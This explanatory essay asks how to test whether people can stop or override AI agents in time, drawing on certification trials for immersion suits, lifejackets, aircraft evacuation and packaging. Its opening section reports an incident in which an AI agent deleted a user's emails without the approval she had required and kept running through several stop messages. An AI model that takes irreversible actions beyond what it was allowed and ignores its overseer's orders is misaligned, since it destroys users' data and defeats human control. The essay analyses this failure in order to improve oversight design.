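# Testing whether people can operate and override AI oversight tools when impaired or short of time

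## What does it mean to test whether people can override an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, monitors an AI system and intervenes when something goes wrong. The overseer may override the system, by replacing, rejecting or reversing something it has decided or done, or stop it altogether. European law requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, having a stop button and an employee assigned to press it is not enough, and someone has to test whether the employee prevents harm by using it.

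Some safety equipment must pass a certification trial before anyone may sell or use it. The trial tests whether people can operate the equipment, and the participants may be first-time users working against a clock in the dark or the cold. A comparable trial for AI would test the oversight interface, which is the set of screens, alerts and controls a person uses to monitor an AI system and intervene in it.

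### The mailbox that emptied itself

An incident in February 2026 involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gives an idea of what such a trial would have to examine. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software or equipment to carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is most useful when it has access to the user's inbox, calendar, programs and chat apps.

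Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, ran an AI agent on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone (her account is reproduced in Willison, 2026). She told the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which summarises the older part of a conversation to make room for more. Her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent started deleting emails.

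Her screenshot shows that she asked what was going on at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Futurism's *Safety Last* places a note about looping until everything old was gone just before her last order. She finally ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down there.

Nearly all of this rests on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer acknowledged in *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) that the story might not be real. Accounts also differ on the damage. Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that an entire inbox was deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only a reported attempt. Later changes to OpenClaw's code do fit Yue's account, though.

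The same PC Gamer article quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that the agent would have aborted if she had just sent "stop". The code confirms that OpenClaw would at least have recognised the word. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the rule before and after the developers changed it. Before the change, apart from the typed command "/stop", a message counted as an order to abort only if the whole of it was one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't count because it had a second word. The software had a way to stop the agent from a phone, but Yue, an AI safety professional typing in a hurry, tried three times without sending a message it recognised.

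### Five steps and a time budget

For an intervention to succeed, five things have to happen in order. The overseer must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and act on that decision. Then the command has to take effect. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Their last stage is worth splitting into the act and its effect because the mailbox case failed there. Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00 and was giving orders by 6:01, but none of the orders she sent from her phone took effect.

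The steps fail for different reasons. An overseer whose phone is in another room won't notice that anything is wrong. Yue's chat window was filled with terminal commands, and an overseer who can't read them may notice a lot of activity without understanding that it is destructive. Someone who does understand may still hesitate, because halting a long job throws away work and the agent might be right. Better alerts help an overseer notice the problem, but they don't help with this hesitation.

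All five steps also draw on the same limited time. Write $T$ for the time budget, the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. The intervention succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}} < T$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent begins deleting files and the loss becomes permanent after 90 seconds. The overseer takes 25 seconds to notice, 20 to understand, 10 to decide and 15 to type a stop command, which takes effect 5 seconds later. The agent stops at 75 seconds, with 15 to spare. Now suppose the software does not recognise the command, which the overseer sent at 70 seconds. The overseer takes 10 more seconds to see that the agent has not stopped and 15 to type a different command, which takes effect 5 seconds later. The agent stops at 100 seconds, 10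 seconds too late to recover the files.

Noticing the problem sooner would help more than speeding up the stop command. Making the command instantaneous would save 5 seconds, and the overseer would still be too late. An alert that cut the noticing time from 25 seconds to 5 would reduce the total to 80 seconds, which is fast enough to save the files despite the failed first attempt.

The inequality is harder to use than it looks, because people differ in speed and because someone has to define harm. Each $t$ stands for a range of times, so the average can fit the time budget even when a large minority of people run out of time. In a mailbox, damage accumulates message by message. If harm begins with the first deleted message, $T$ is close to zero. If deleted mail goes to a recoverable trash folder and harm means permanent loss, $T$ may be days. A designer can therefore lengthen the time budget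 by making the agent's actions reversible or slower, even if people respond no faster.

Sometimes that is the only option. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of documented incidents that also includes Yue's mailbox, lists a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Probably no interface could get an ordinary person through all five steps in that time.

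### Watching, answering an alert, reviewing afterwards

A time limit affects the overseer differently depending on the kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish continuous, event-triggered and scheduled monitoring. For designing a trial, the useful division is between watching an AI system continuously, responding to its alerts, and reviewing its work afterwards.

When a person has to watch an AI system continuously, the time they take to notice a problem counts against the time they have to override it, and they get worse at noticing the longer they watch. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the more reliable the automation is, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A time limit on the response is easy to set, but the length of the wait beforehand matters as much, and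 a short trial will tend to make it too short. A participant who knows that something will go wrong in the next five minutes is in a different position from someone who has watched the same agent behave well for weeks, as Yue had.

When software watches for problems and alerts a person to them, the person is free to do other things in the meantime. But by the time the alert appears, detection has already used some of the time available to intervene, and the person still has to turn away from what they were doing. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over control. That figure may not apply to people overseeing software, but it is three times as long as the database deletion took. A fair trial of an alert would interrupt participants in the middle of real work and give them only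 the time that remains once the alert appears.

A request for approval is a special case. As long as the agent waits for an answer, nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and $T$ is as long as the overseer likes. The risk is instead that a person with a queue of requests may approve them too quickly. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says without enough checking. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can encourage it by rewarding quick acceptance. Yue had in effect asked for approval requests, but only in a conversation, so the safeguard was lost when her instruction disappeared from it.

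Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent it, but the reviewer can still reverse it while reversal is possible and can prevent the next one. Gaube and colleagues describe longer-term oversight that uses aggregate data over days or weeks for this purpose. Seconds rarely matter in this kind of review, so timing each record would measure very little. The main pressure on the reviewer is workload, so a sensible test would set a pace, such as forty records in an hour, and count how many bad decisions the reviewer misses.

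### Usability tests, functional tests and model tests

After the mailbox incident, Crawford asked how anyone could make sure that such systems are "rigorously tested". The answer depends on what the tester wants to learn, and three kinds of test are easy to confuse.

A functional test checks whether the control works. OpenClaw's code already had one, which fed the word "stop" to the function that recognises abort messages and checked that the function returned "true". The old rule passed that test, and would still have passed it while Yue was typing.

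A test of the AI model's behaviour measures whether the system does what it should, such as continuing to respect an instruction to wait. Yue's weeks with the toy inbox were an informal test of this kind, under conditions much easier than the real ones. Wang and colleagues observe that safety benchmarks for agents fix the user's role and measure whether the model behaved safely. These benchmarks do not vary what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent or whether anyone could undo the result, because those depend on how someone set up the agent. A good score indicates that trouble will be rarer, but does not show what an overseer can do when it happens.

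A usability test checks whether people can use the control to get the result they need. For the mailbox, testers would give participants a phone, let an agent start deleting messages, and count how many participants stop it in time. Even a small test like this would probably have revealed the problem with "STOP OPENCLAW", because it would have shown what frightened people actually type.

OpenClaw's developers learned this only from one user's bad experience. They first widened the list of stop phrases from six entries to twenty, among them "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". At that stage, an automated test still required that "do not do that" not count. In the release notes about two days after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added that phrase too. The whole message still has to match an entry, presumably so that a request to stop sending newsletters does not shut everything down.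 The right balance between missed stop requests and accidental shutdowns depends on how people phrase things under pressure, which usability testing can examine.

The repaired control has its own gaps. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's phrases but no longer includes "wait". To stop processes the agent has started in the background, the user has to ask the agent itself to run a separate command containing a session identifier. So a person could stop the conversation and leave a deletion running. A trial should therefore count the stop as complete only when the system is in a safe state, meaning that neither it nor anything it started does further harm.

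Other products have controls that work but may still be hard to use. According to GitHub's *Cancel and roll back*, pressing Escape in the command-line version of its Copilot coding agent brings up a reminder, and a second press cancels the running operation only if it comes within half a second. If prompts are queued, the second press removes the latest one instead. A script that sends two keystrokes a tenth of a second apart will always meet that limit, but someone with cold hands might have difficulty.

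These tests can't replace one another. A usability trial on the real product also tests the control, but only in the few situations participants happen to create, whereas automated functional tests can cover thousands. Tests of the model roughly indicate how often an overseer will have to step in and how quickly the agent does damage, and a realistic value of $T$ has to come from these tests.

### Participants, conditions and the pass rule

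A usability test becomes something like a certification trial once the organisers fix who takes part, under what conditions, and what result is good enough. Often they will want naive participants, people who have not used or rehearsed with the product. Yue was far from naive. Beginners might do worse, or they might do better by starting with a plain "stop", which PC Gamer's writer thought would be the very first thing to try. It is easy to guess either way, which is a good reason to run the trial.

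The test conditions may include impairment, which is anything that makes a person less able to do the task, such as fatigue, cold, gloves, darkness, alcohol or distraction. The organisers then plant an error, called a seeded fault, and see who catches it.

The pass rule, fixed before the trial, defines which result counts as a pass. For example, an invented rule might require at least 18 of 20 participants to bring the agent to a safe state within 60 seconds of the first sign of trouble, and allow no more than one participant to halt it during a session in which nothing is wrong. The first requirement limits misses, which are faults that nobody acts on in time. The second limits false interventions. Without it, a participant could pass by stopping the agent as soon as the session began.

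## How do certification trials use untrained people, time limits and harsh conditions?

For decades, shipping and aviation regulators have approved equipment using seemingly arbitrary rules, such as requiring 18 of 20 people to finish a task within 60 seconds. Before a trial can start, the organisers must settle the participants, the exact task, the conditions, the time allowed and the pass rule. Regulators differ on all five, sometimes for the same type of equipment.

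### Immersion suits

An immersion suit is a waterproof suit that covers the whole body except the face and slows heat loss in cold water. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the basic time limit in its Life-Saving Appliance Code. The Code, as reproduced in iMariners' *Immersion Suit SOLAS Requirements*, requires that a person be able to unpack the suit and put it on without help within 2 minutes. This includes the time to put on any clothing worn with the suit, put on a lifejacket if the suit needs one, and inflate any chambers that are filled by mouth.

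The IMO Maritime Safety Committee's *Revised standardized life-saving appliance evaluation and test report forms (personal life-saving appliances)* (2025) sets a time limit for putting on suits without built-in insulation. Testers recruit at least six able-bodied people, with a lighter and a heavier person in each of three height bands. After watching a demonstration, each person must finish putting on the suit in under 2 minutes, so one slow person is enough to fail it. The form does not require participants to be new to the suit, and after the demonstration they would not be entirely untrained.

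The US Coast Guard's immersion suit trial, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart 160.171—Immersion Suits*, uses seven men and three women who are unfamiliar with the particular suit. Out of sight of the others, each person gets one minute to examine the suit and the manufacturer's emergency instructions, which may contain no more than 50 words plus illustrations. The person then puts on the suit, including gloves and accessories, as fast as possible, without a chair or anything to lean on. Anyone who hasn't finished after 2 minutes takes the suit off, watches a demonstration and tries again. The suit passes if at least nine of the ten people put it on within 2 minutes on either attempt.

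That second attempt makes the trial easier to pass than it first appears. If all ten people failed with the printed instructions and nine succeeded after the demonstration, the suit would still pass. The performance requirement behind the test is stricter. Under the February 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, a person must be able to put the suit on correctly within two minutes after reading the instructions, and the requirement doesn't mention a demonstration. A shipowner who wanted to know how passengers would cope with only the card on the storage bag would need the first-attempt times, but the pass rule doesn't depend on them.

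The US trial tests whether people can still use their hands after being in cold water. Each of the ten participants spends an hour in water at 5 °C wearing the suit, then has to pick up a wooden pencil 9.5 mm thick from a flat table with one hand, shift it into position with the same hand, and write. At least eight must succeed, and a physician is present throughout. The regulation sets no time limit for the task. The IMO form for non-insulated suits includes a similar task with a pencil 8 to 10 mm thick. It requires every participant to succeed, but doesn't require an hour in cold water first. Presumably the pencil represents the things a survivor might have to grip, such as a whistle or a line.

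Both sets of rules also use a temperature of −30 °C, but the IMO uses it to test human performance and the Coast Guard uses it mainly to test materials. In the IMO trial, the packed suit spends 24 hours in a refrigerated chamber, and the participants then have 5 minutes instead of 2 to put it on. The Coast Guard puts two suits through ten cycles of heat and cold, after which two people who have already passed the donning test unpack them and put them on, with no time limit. The laboratory may take the suits out of the chamber first, and the suits pass if they show no damage.

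Time pressure has also influenced which designs the Coast Guard accepts. In its rule in the Federal Register (1987), it continued to refuse uninsulated suits that lack their own buoyancy, although the international treaty permitted them. The wearer of such a suit needs woollen layers underneath and a life preserver on top, and the Coast Guard warned that the extra time to put these on could lead to deaths. The IMO addresses the same concern by including the time to put on the extra items in the 2-minute limit.

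Some of the suit's effects have no obvious absolute limit, so the US rule compares each person's times with and without the suit, which keeps slow walkers from counting against it. Participants walk a 30-metre course without the suit and then again in it, on a wet floor. Their average time in the suit may be at most 1.25 times their average without it, and the same ratio applies to climbing a ladder.

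An independent laboratory accepted by the Coast Guard has to run these tests, but it tests the design with people only once. After approval, one suit in every 100 produced gets a buoyancy test and a visual examination, and nobody has to repeat the donning trial.

### Lifejackets

The Maritime Safety Committee's forms for lifejackets require the donning trial to use at least 12 able-bodied people who are completely unfamiliar with the lifejacket. Between a third and a half must be female, and the testers choose participants to cover a grid of heights from under 1.5 metres to over 1.9 metres and weights from 40 kilograms to over 120. The smallest participants need not be adults.

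In the first round, participants wear ordinary indoor clothing and get no help or demonstration. The lifejacket lies face up on the floor with its fastenings as they would be in storage. Everyone hears the same order to put it on as quickly as possible and adjust it snugly so that they can abandon ship. Timing runs from the order until the person says they have finished. At least 75% of the group, or nine people out of 12, must succeed within 1 minute.

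Anyone who took longer or did not finish then receives a demonstration or instruction and tries again, and must succeed within a minute. Finally, the whole group repeats the task in heavy-weather clothing, including a hooded arctic parka and warm cotton gloves, and everyone must again succeed within a minute. The rules therefore allow failures only on the first attempt, when a quarter of the group may fail to work out the lifejacket for themselves.

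By the time participants put on gloves, they have already handled the lifejacket with bare hands at least once, and some have had a lesson. The trial therefore never tests newcomers in gloves, who are probably the people most likely to struggle on a real winter deck.

Under the test forms, a person who puts the lifejacket on substantially correctly but leaves a fastening loose can still pass. The testers have the person jump into the water and float with it exactly as worn, and they count the attempt as successful if the lifejacket performs acceptably.

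Another part of the approval covers people who cannot help themselves. Putting an unconscious person in a pool would be dangerous, so good swimmers imitate one. A participant lies face down with their feet supported, relaxes the arms, legs and neck in turn, and breathes out as the head sinks into the water. A tester then releases the feet and measures how long the lifejacket takes to lift the mouth clear of the water. The forms specify good swimmers because other people can rarely relax enough.

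The pass rule for this test is relative. Each person does it six times in the new lifejacket and six times in a reference lifejacket of a standard design, and the testers discard the fastest and slowest result from each set. If $\bar{t}$ is the average turning time over the whole group, the new lifejacket needs

$$\bar{t}_{\text{new}} \leq \bar{t}_{\text{reference}} + 1 \text{ second}$$

Every participant must also finish face up with nose and mouth out of the water. Because the same people test both lifejackets on the same day, an unusually heavy or tense group affects both averages. A regulator can use this kind of comparison without knowing the ideal turning time, as long as the reference lifejacket is good enough.

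### Evacuating an aircraft

Unlike putting on a lifejacket, leaving an aircraft depends on everyone else in the aisle, so the trial tests a full cabin of people together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to show that an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats can be emptied in an emergency. According to the FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), all passengers and crew must be on the ground, or on a ramp beside the wing where the rules allow one, within 90 seconds. The trial uses the maximum number of passengers for which the manufacturer wants approval.

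*Appendix J to Part 25—Emergency Evacuation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions. The passengers must be in normal health. At least 40% must be female, at least 35% must be over 50, and at least 15% must be both. Some carry life-size dolls that represent infants, three in total. People who maintain or operate the aircraft as part of their job may not act as passengers, and nobody may have taken part in such a trial in the previous six months. The manufacturer may not describe or rehearse the evacuation for the participants.

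Crew members must know how to operate the exits and emergency equipment, and if the trial must also satisfy airline rules, the flight attendants must come from regular airline service. The trial therefore tests naive passengers and trained staff together. In its guidance, the FAA tries to limit special preparation by asking for more crew members than the trial needs, so that it can choose who takes part. The guidance also excludes instructors and others who would know more about such trials than an ordinary flight attendant.

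Only one exit from each pair opens, and nobody on board knows in advance which ones. The FAA recommends covering the windows from outside and putting cameras at every exit, because cameras at only some exits could reveal which ones will open. Passengers also shouldn't learn the time limit or what proportion of the exits will work. They may receive the pre-takeoff briefing. Staff then scatter bags, pillows and blankets in the aisles, with roughly one bag for each row of seats. The normal cabin lights then go out as the signal to start. Until then, the flight attendants must sit strapped in with their hands off the buckles.

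Before 2004, the rule for evacuation trials called for "dark of night" conditions. It now allows up to 0.3 foot-candles (about 3 lux) of light outside the aircraft, roughly the light in a cabin with only its emergency lighting on. According to the FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (2004), this lets the person directing the trial see problems and halt it sooner. Some commenters on the proposal objected that no research supported the chosen level and that the light would speed up the evacuation. The FAA had run no specific tests of this, and argued that the crew, the escape equipment and the aircraft's own lighting mattered more than the outside light.

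The same amendment lets manufacturers inflate the escape slides before the trial, because in at least two earlier cases someone left the aircraft before the slide was ready. A manufacturer that does this must separately measure how long it takes to open and prepare an exit, and account for that time in the result.

These changes were made because full-scale trials can injure participants. The FAA reviewed 19 full-scale trials held between 1972 and 1991 and found 269 injuries among 5,797 participants. One injury, in a McDonnell Douglas trial, left a participant paralysed. In its second attempt to certify its MD-11 airliner, in December 1992, the company used level platforms or gentle ramps instead of slides and lit the outside of the aircraft.

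The time limit has changed too. The FAA's first evacuation rule, which took effect for airlines in 1965, allowed 120 seconds. In 1967 the FAA cut the limit to 90 seconds and introduced a trial for manufacturers. It attributes the reduction mainly to better escape equipment, such as inflatable slides. At least in this case, the limit depended on what equipment could achieve, not only on a time budget.

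If an evacuation trial takes longer than 90 seconds, the FAA may still approve the aircraft for fewer seats, depending mainly on why the trial failed. In the FAA's example, 420 of 440 passengers are out after 90 seconds, and the aircraft may be approved for up to 420 seats. To try again for the full number, the manufacturer has to identify and correct the cause and recruit different passengers and crew. A person who fails the US immersion-suit test, by contrast, gets a demonstration and a second attempt on the spot.

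### When calculation can replace a full evacuation

Because full trials injure people, the FAA will consider, case by case, a combination of analysis and smaller tests instead for any new or modified aircraft. The smaller tests might measure how quickly a new door opens, or how well the crew can direct passengers when everyone walks out onto platforms. Since 1978, analysis alone has not satisfied the rules, and the FAA still expects a full trial if analysis and smaller tests cannot establish how a design change affects evacuation. Relevant changes include different exits, more passengers and even a new position for the flight attendants' seats.

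The calculation treats each exit as a queue. If $n$ people use an exit, the total time is the time until the first person reaches the ground plus the average interval between people for everyone after that:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{preparation}} + (n-1)\,\bar{t}_{\text{interval}}$$

The guidance includes example figures from the certification of the Boeing 757-200. At the front left door, preparation took 8.1 seconds and people followed each other at intervals of 0.847 seconds, so the formula gives about 75 seconds for 80 people. At the fourth door on the left, preparation took 10.0 seconds and the interval was 1.154 seconds, so 80 people would need about 101 seconds and the evacuation would fail. No more than 70 people could use that door in time. The result depends on how the crew divide passengers between the doors, so the manufacturer must support its assumed division with evidence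 from earlier trials.

A calculated time below 90 seconds isn't enough on its own. The seconds left over at all the exits used should also add up to at least 9, or the manufacturer can repeat the calculation with slower exit flows and longer preparation times than the averages from past trials. As of the 2012 guidance, the FAA had not found any computer simulation program acceptable as a replacement for a full trial.

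Averages predict the time for a queue better than the time for a person acting alone, because a queue's time is the sum of many intervals and quick people partly make up for slow ones. The formula would therefore be a poor model of one overseer who has to stop one AI agent.

Replacing full trials was controversial. In the early 1990s, the FAA's advisory working group on evacuation, which included manufacturers, unions and passenger associations, couldn't agree on its report. Representatives of three organisations objected that the group had not systematically studied the causes of the injuries, and that its approach would effectively eliminate the full-scale trial instead of making it safer. Their objection has some force, because the calculation relies on data from past trials and provides little information about designs that differ greatly from earlier ones. The FAA requires supporting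 tests to provide that missing information.

### Packaging that one group must fail to open

Unlike the usual trial, a trial of child-resistant packaging has to show that some people cannot operate the product. The US rules, in part 1700 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, use two separate groups. The first is children aged 42 to 51 months, tested in batches of 50 up to a maximum of 200. Two children at a time sit in a familiar, well-lit place without distractions, and an adult asks them to open the package and gives them 5 minutes. If they don't succeed, the adult silently opens a package in front of them, tells them they may use their teeth if they haven't already, and gives them another 5 minutes.

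At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end of the second period. For packs that hold doses separately, such as blister packs, a child counts as having opened the pack after getting out more than eight units, or fewer if a smaller number could cause serious injury or illness.

The second group consists of 100 adults aged 50 to 70. They receive the package with its printed instructions and have 5 minutes to open it and, if it is reclosable, close it properly. They then get an identical package and have 1 minute to do the same. At least 90% must succeed in both periods. The first period gives people time to learn how the package works before the second tests whether they can use it.

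A package has to meet both requirements because either is easy to meet alone, with a welded steel box that no child could open or an open dish that any adult could use. The designer of an oversight interface similarly has to limit both misses and false interventions. The packaging trial sets a separate numerical limit for each kind of error, so a very good result on one cannot hide a bad result on the other.

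### Radios for unskilled people in gloves

Some requirements about ordinary users don't come with a trial. Ships carry portable radios for use in lifeboats and liferafts, where the person holding one may never have used a marine radio. The IMO's 2003 performance standard for these radios, resolution MSC.149(77), requires them to be usable by unskilled people and by people wearing the gloves specified for immersion suits. Everything except choosing a channel must be possible with one hand, and the radio must be ready to use within 5 seconds of being switched on.

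The 5-second limit applies to the equipment. The standard doesn't set a time limit for an unskilled person to make a call, a number of participants or the share who must succeed. A manufacturer can decide that a button is large enough for a glove without giving the radio to an unskilled person. The wording about users is as demanding as in the lifejacket rules, but those rules also define what evidence would show that a product falls short.

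### Where the trials agree and differ

Laid side by side, the rules look like this:

| Trial | Who takes part | Task | Conditions | Time limit | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO non-insulated suit | At least 6 people, after a demonstration | Unpack and put on | Ordinary temperature; then −30 °C | 2 minutes; 5 minutes in the cold | Everyone |
| US immersion suit | 10 people new to the suit | Put on completely | After one minute with the suit and instructions | 2 minutes | 9 of 10, in either of two attempts |
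| US suit gloves | The same 10 people | Pick up a pencil and write | After an hour in water at 5 °C | None | 8 of 10 |
| IMO lifejacket | At least 12 people new to the lifejacket | Put on and adjust | Indoor clothes; then parka and gloves | 1 minute | 75% without instruction; everyone in later rounds |
| Aircraft evacuation | Full cabin of unrehearsed passengers, with trained crew | Reach the ground | Dim light, blocked aisles, half the paired exits | 90 seconds | Everyone, as a group |
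| Packaging, children | 50 to 200 children | Open | Familiar room; demonstration halfway | Two periods of 5 minutes | 85% fail at first, 80% overall |
| Packaging, older adults | 100 adults | Open and close | Printed instructions | 5 minutes, then 1 minute | 90% |
| Survival-craft radio | Unskilled people, number not set | Operate | Immersion-suit gloves | None for the user | None for a group of users |

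Except for the radio, the rules all set a number in advance, and most of the tasks end in something an observer can check, such as a fastened suit or two feet on the ground. The numbers vary more than the differences in danger would suggest. A lifejacket can pass even if a quarter of newcomers fail at first, whereas an escape respirator, which supplies breathable air to someone leaving a mine or similar place, must work for everyone who tries it. But the respirator test in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 84.306*, uses only three people, of different sizes, who each get the manufacturer's instructions and must isolate their lungs from the surrounding air within 30 seconds. Success by all three can be weaker evidence than a lower success rate in a large group.

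The trials differ most in whether they produce individual or group results. A suit or lifejacket trial produces a separate result for each person, so the testers can see whether small or large people had trouble. An evacuation is judged by one time, which is when the last person gets out. That is the right measure for a crowd, because one person hesitating at a door delays everyone behind, but it means each evacuation gives only one result, even with hundreds of participants.

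The participants in these trials are healthy, and the hardship comes almost entirely from their surroundings or clothing. The test of how well an immersion suit keeps people warm can last six hours in water close to freezing. The Code of Federal Regulations requires participants to have a normal night's sleep, a balanced meal and no alcohol for 24 hours before this test. These precautions protect the participants and make results easier to compare, but they exclude fatigue and the effects of alcohol, which might well impair someone in a real emergency.

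The trials also make it easy to know when to act. Participants in the suit and lifejacket trials start when told to, and aircraft passengers know they have come to take part in an evacuation, though not when the lights will go out. No participant has to notice, during an otherwise normal day, that something has gone wrong. These trials mainly measure one of the five steps in an intervention, the act itself, although the evacuation also requires the crew to discover which exits work and decide where to send people.

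## What does a pass in such a trial prove?

A pass shows that a particular group of people did a task in time, under conditions the organisers chose. But regulators and buyers want to know whether other people will manage it in a real emergency. Studies of immersion suits, lifejackets and airliners give reasons to doubt that a pass predicts this. Emergencies are usually harder than trials, and even a perfect score from a small group is weak evidence that failures are rare.

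### Two approved suits on a moving platform

Mallam, Small and MacKinnon (2012) tested whether beginners could put on an immersion suit within the 2 minutes that the Canadian standard allows. They recruited 18 men and 14 women, mostly in their early twenties, who had never used such a suit or worked at sea. Half the group used one model and half used another, both approved by Canada's transport department. Everyone studied written instructions for five minutes, heard a spoken explanation, and then put on their suit seven times.

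They did this on a platform that could stay level, tilt by 15 degrees or reproduce the recorded motion of a fishing vessel, with the room lights on or off. The first and last attempts were always on a level platform with the lights on, and the other five combinations came in between, in random order.

Of the 215 attempts with usable video, 56 took longer than 2 minutes, a failure rate that Mallam and colleagues report as 26.1%. The slowest took 299 seconds. The average time was 102.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so the average alone would have looked like a comfortable pass.

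The same approval covered two suit models that took people different times to put on, averaging 115.9 seconds for one and 90.1 for the other. The gloves and face shield accounted for most of the difference. The steps that matter most for survival, such as getting into the suit, pulling up the hood and closing the zip, took about a minute with either model, but on eight occasions people needed more than 2 minutes for these steps alone.

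With practice, the average time fell from 116.4 seconds on the first attempt to 76.7 on the seventh, under identical conditions. Mallam and colleagues found no significant effect of darkness or motion on speed, but they compared those attempts with each person's first, when nobody had practised. The practice people gained in between may have hidden a slowdown caused by darkness or motion. The dark, moving platform still produced the slowest average, at 125.6 seconds. Testing each condition on a new group of beginners would separate the effects of practice from those of the conditions.

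Under the heading "Not a Worst-Case Scenario, or Even Close", Mallam and colleagues list how they made the task easier than it would be at sea. The suits were new, fitted the participants and lay in front of them. Participants tied back long hair, took off their glasses and wore trainers that many of them could kick off. They were wide awake and knew that the signal would come within two minutes. In the thesis from the same project, *Donning Times of Marine Abandonment Immersion Suits Under Simulated Evacuation Conditions*, Mallam (2012) adds that a laboratory can hardly reproduce how people react when their lives are in danger.

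### How an average can hide failures

Both models would have passed a trial that judged them by their average time. To see how many failures an average can hide, suppose that the times follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The 2-minute limit is then less than half a standard deviation above the average:

$$\frac{120 - 102.7}{39.6} \approx 0.44$$

About 33% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so a third of all attempts could be too slow even if the average is 17 seconds under the limit.

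The observed share was lower, at 26.1%, probably because the times weren't symmetrical. A jammed zip can stretch an attempt to five minutes, but nobody can put on a suit in 5 seconds. A few very slow attempts raise both the average and the standard deviation, leaving more than half of the attempts below the average. Brünig, Galea and colleagues (2021), in *A methodology for collecting donning times of thermal protective immersion suits*, found this lopsided shape in a later trial. Their times looked log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

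A log-normal distribution with the average and standard deviation from the Canadian experiment puts about 27% of attempts over 2 minutes, close to the observed share. The slowest attempt took 299 seconds. A time at least that long would occur about once in 900 attempts under the log-normal distribution, compared with about once in 2.8 million under the normal distribution.

The close match may be partly luck, because the 215 attempts mix two models of suit, and complete beginners with people who had already done it six times. Counting how many people miss the limit is safer, and most certification rules do this. The turning test for lifejackets instead compares group averages, so several quick turns can make up for one dangerously slow one.

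### When the clock starts and stops

Brünig and colleagues also question how certification trials measure these times. The IMO's test uses only six healthy adults, and its rules don't control how much experience they have with immersion suits. The International Organization for Standardization's equivalent calls for people who are familiar with the suit, although most cruise passengers would be beginners. Brünig and colleagues also criticise the Canadian average because most of the attempts behind it came from people who had already put on the suit at least once.

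For their own trial, in Norway, they recruited 96 members of the public aged 18 to 72 and chose a non-insulated suit intended for passenger ships. Timing began when an instructor shouted "GO" and ended when the participant raised both hands overhead. A researcher then checked five details, including the hood and the zip.

In preliminary results from 65 people, more than 30% took longer than 2 minutes to put on the suit. Their times excluded opening the packaging, reading the instructions and putting on the lifejacket that goes with the suit. In a smaller group who received vacuum-packed suits, about half took longer than 2 minutes in total. The two groups differed in other ways, but much of the gap presumably comes from when timing started. A trial with an AI agent could likewise start timing at the first harmful action, at the alert or when the overseer reaches for the stop button. Only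 timing from the first harmful action includes the time it takes to notice that something is wrong.

Over 60% of the Norwegian participants made at least one mistake, yet most of them called the suit easy or very easy to put on. Asking people whether equipment is easy to use is evidently a poor substitute for checking whether they use it correctly. Watching a video beforehand reduced mistakes, but people with printed instructions made as many as people with no instructions. Zips also broke in 11 of 84 attempts, though reusing many of the suits may have weakened them.

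### Lifejackets tested in swimwear

Sometimes a trial leaves out a condition that nearly every user will face. In 2017, British accident investigators reported on three seafarers who had drowned in calm conditions while wearing lifejackets. Rescuers found them face down. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for amendments to the LSA Code and Resolution MSC.81(70)* (2019), a review confirmed that the lifejackets had valid approvals and that the testers had followed the rules, which had people test the lifejackets in swimwear rather than ordinary clothes.

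A group of officials, lifeboat experts, manufacturers and sea survival specialists then ran 2,856 tests of whether lifejackets turn people over. In the final set, 14 people in standardised clothing tried eight approved models. For 10 of the 14, a lifejacket failed at least once to turn them over and bring their mouth clear of the water.

The 71% figure is not the lifejackets' failure rate. If everyone tried every model, as few as 10 failures in 112 pairings of person and lifejacket could have produced it. Two of the eight models never failed to turn anyone, so a better design was possible. Those two had 173 and 191 newtons of buoyancy, but three models with buoyancy between these values did not meet all the group's criteria, which suggests that adding foam alone would not have been enough.

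The experiment also exposed a weakness in comparing new lifejackets with a reference model. The reference lifejacket performed questionably on people in clothes, so a new design could match it and still leave someone face down. The European proposal called for an extra test in standardised clothing, with an average turning time of no more than 5 seconds. It would also have ended the exception that let a lifejacket fail to turn someone without penalty if the reference model had failed to turn the same person. The IMO's safety committee had agreed to consider changes, but warned against concluding that existing lifejackets were unsafe.

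### What evacuation trials leave out

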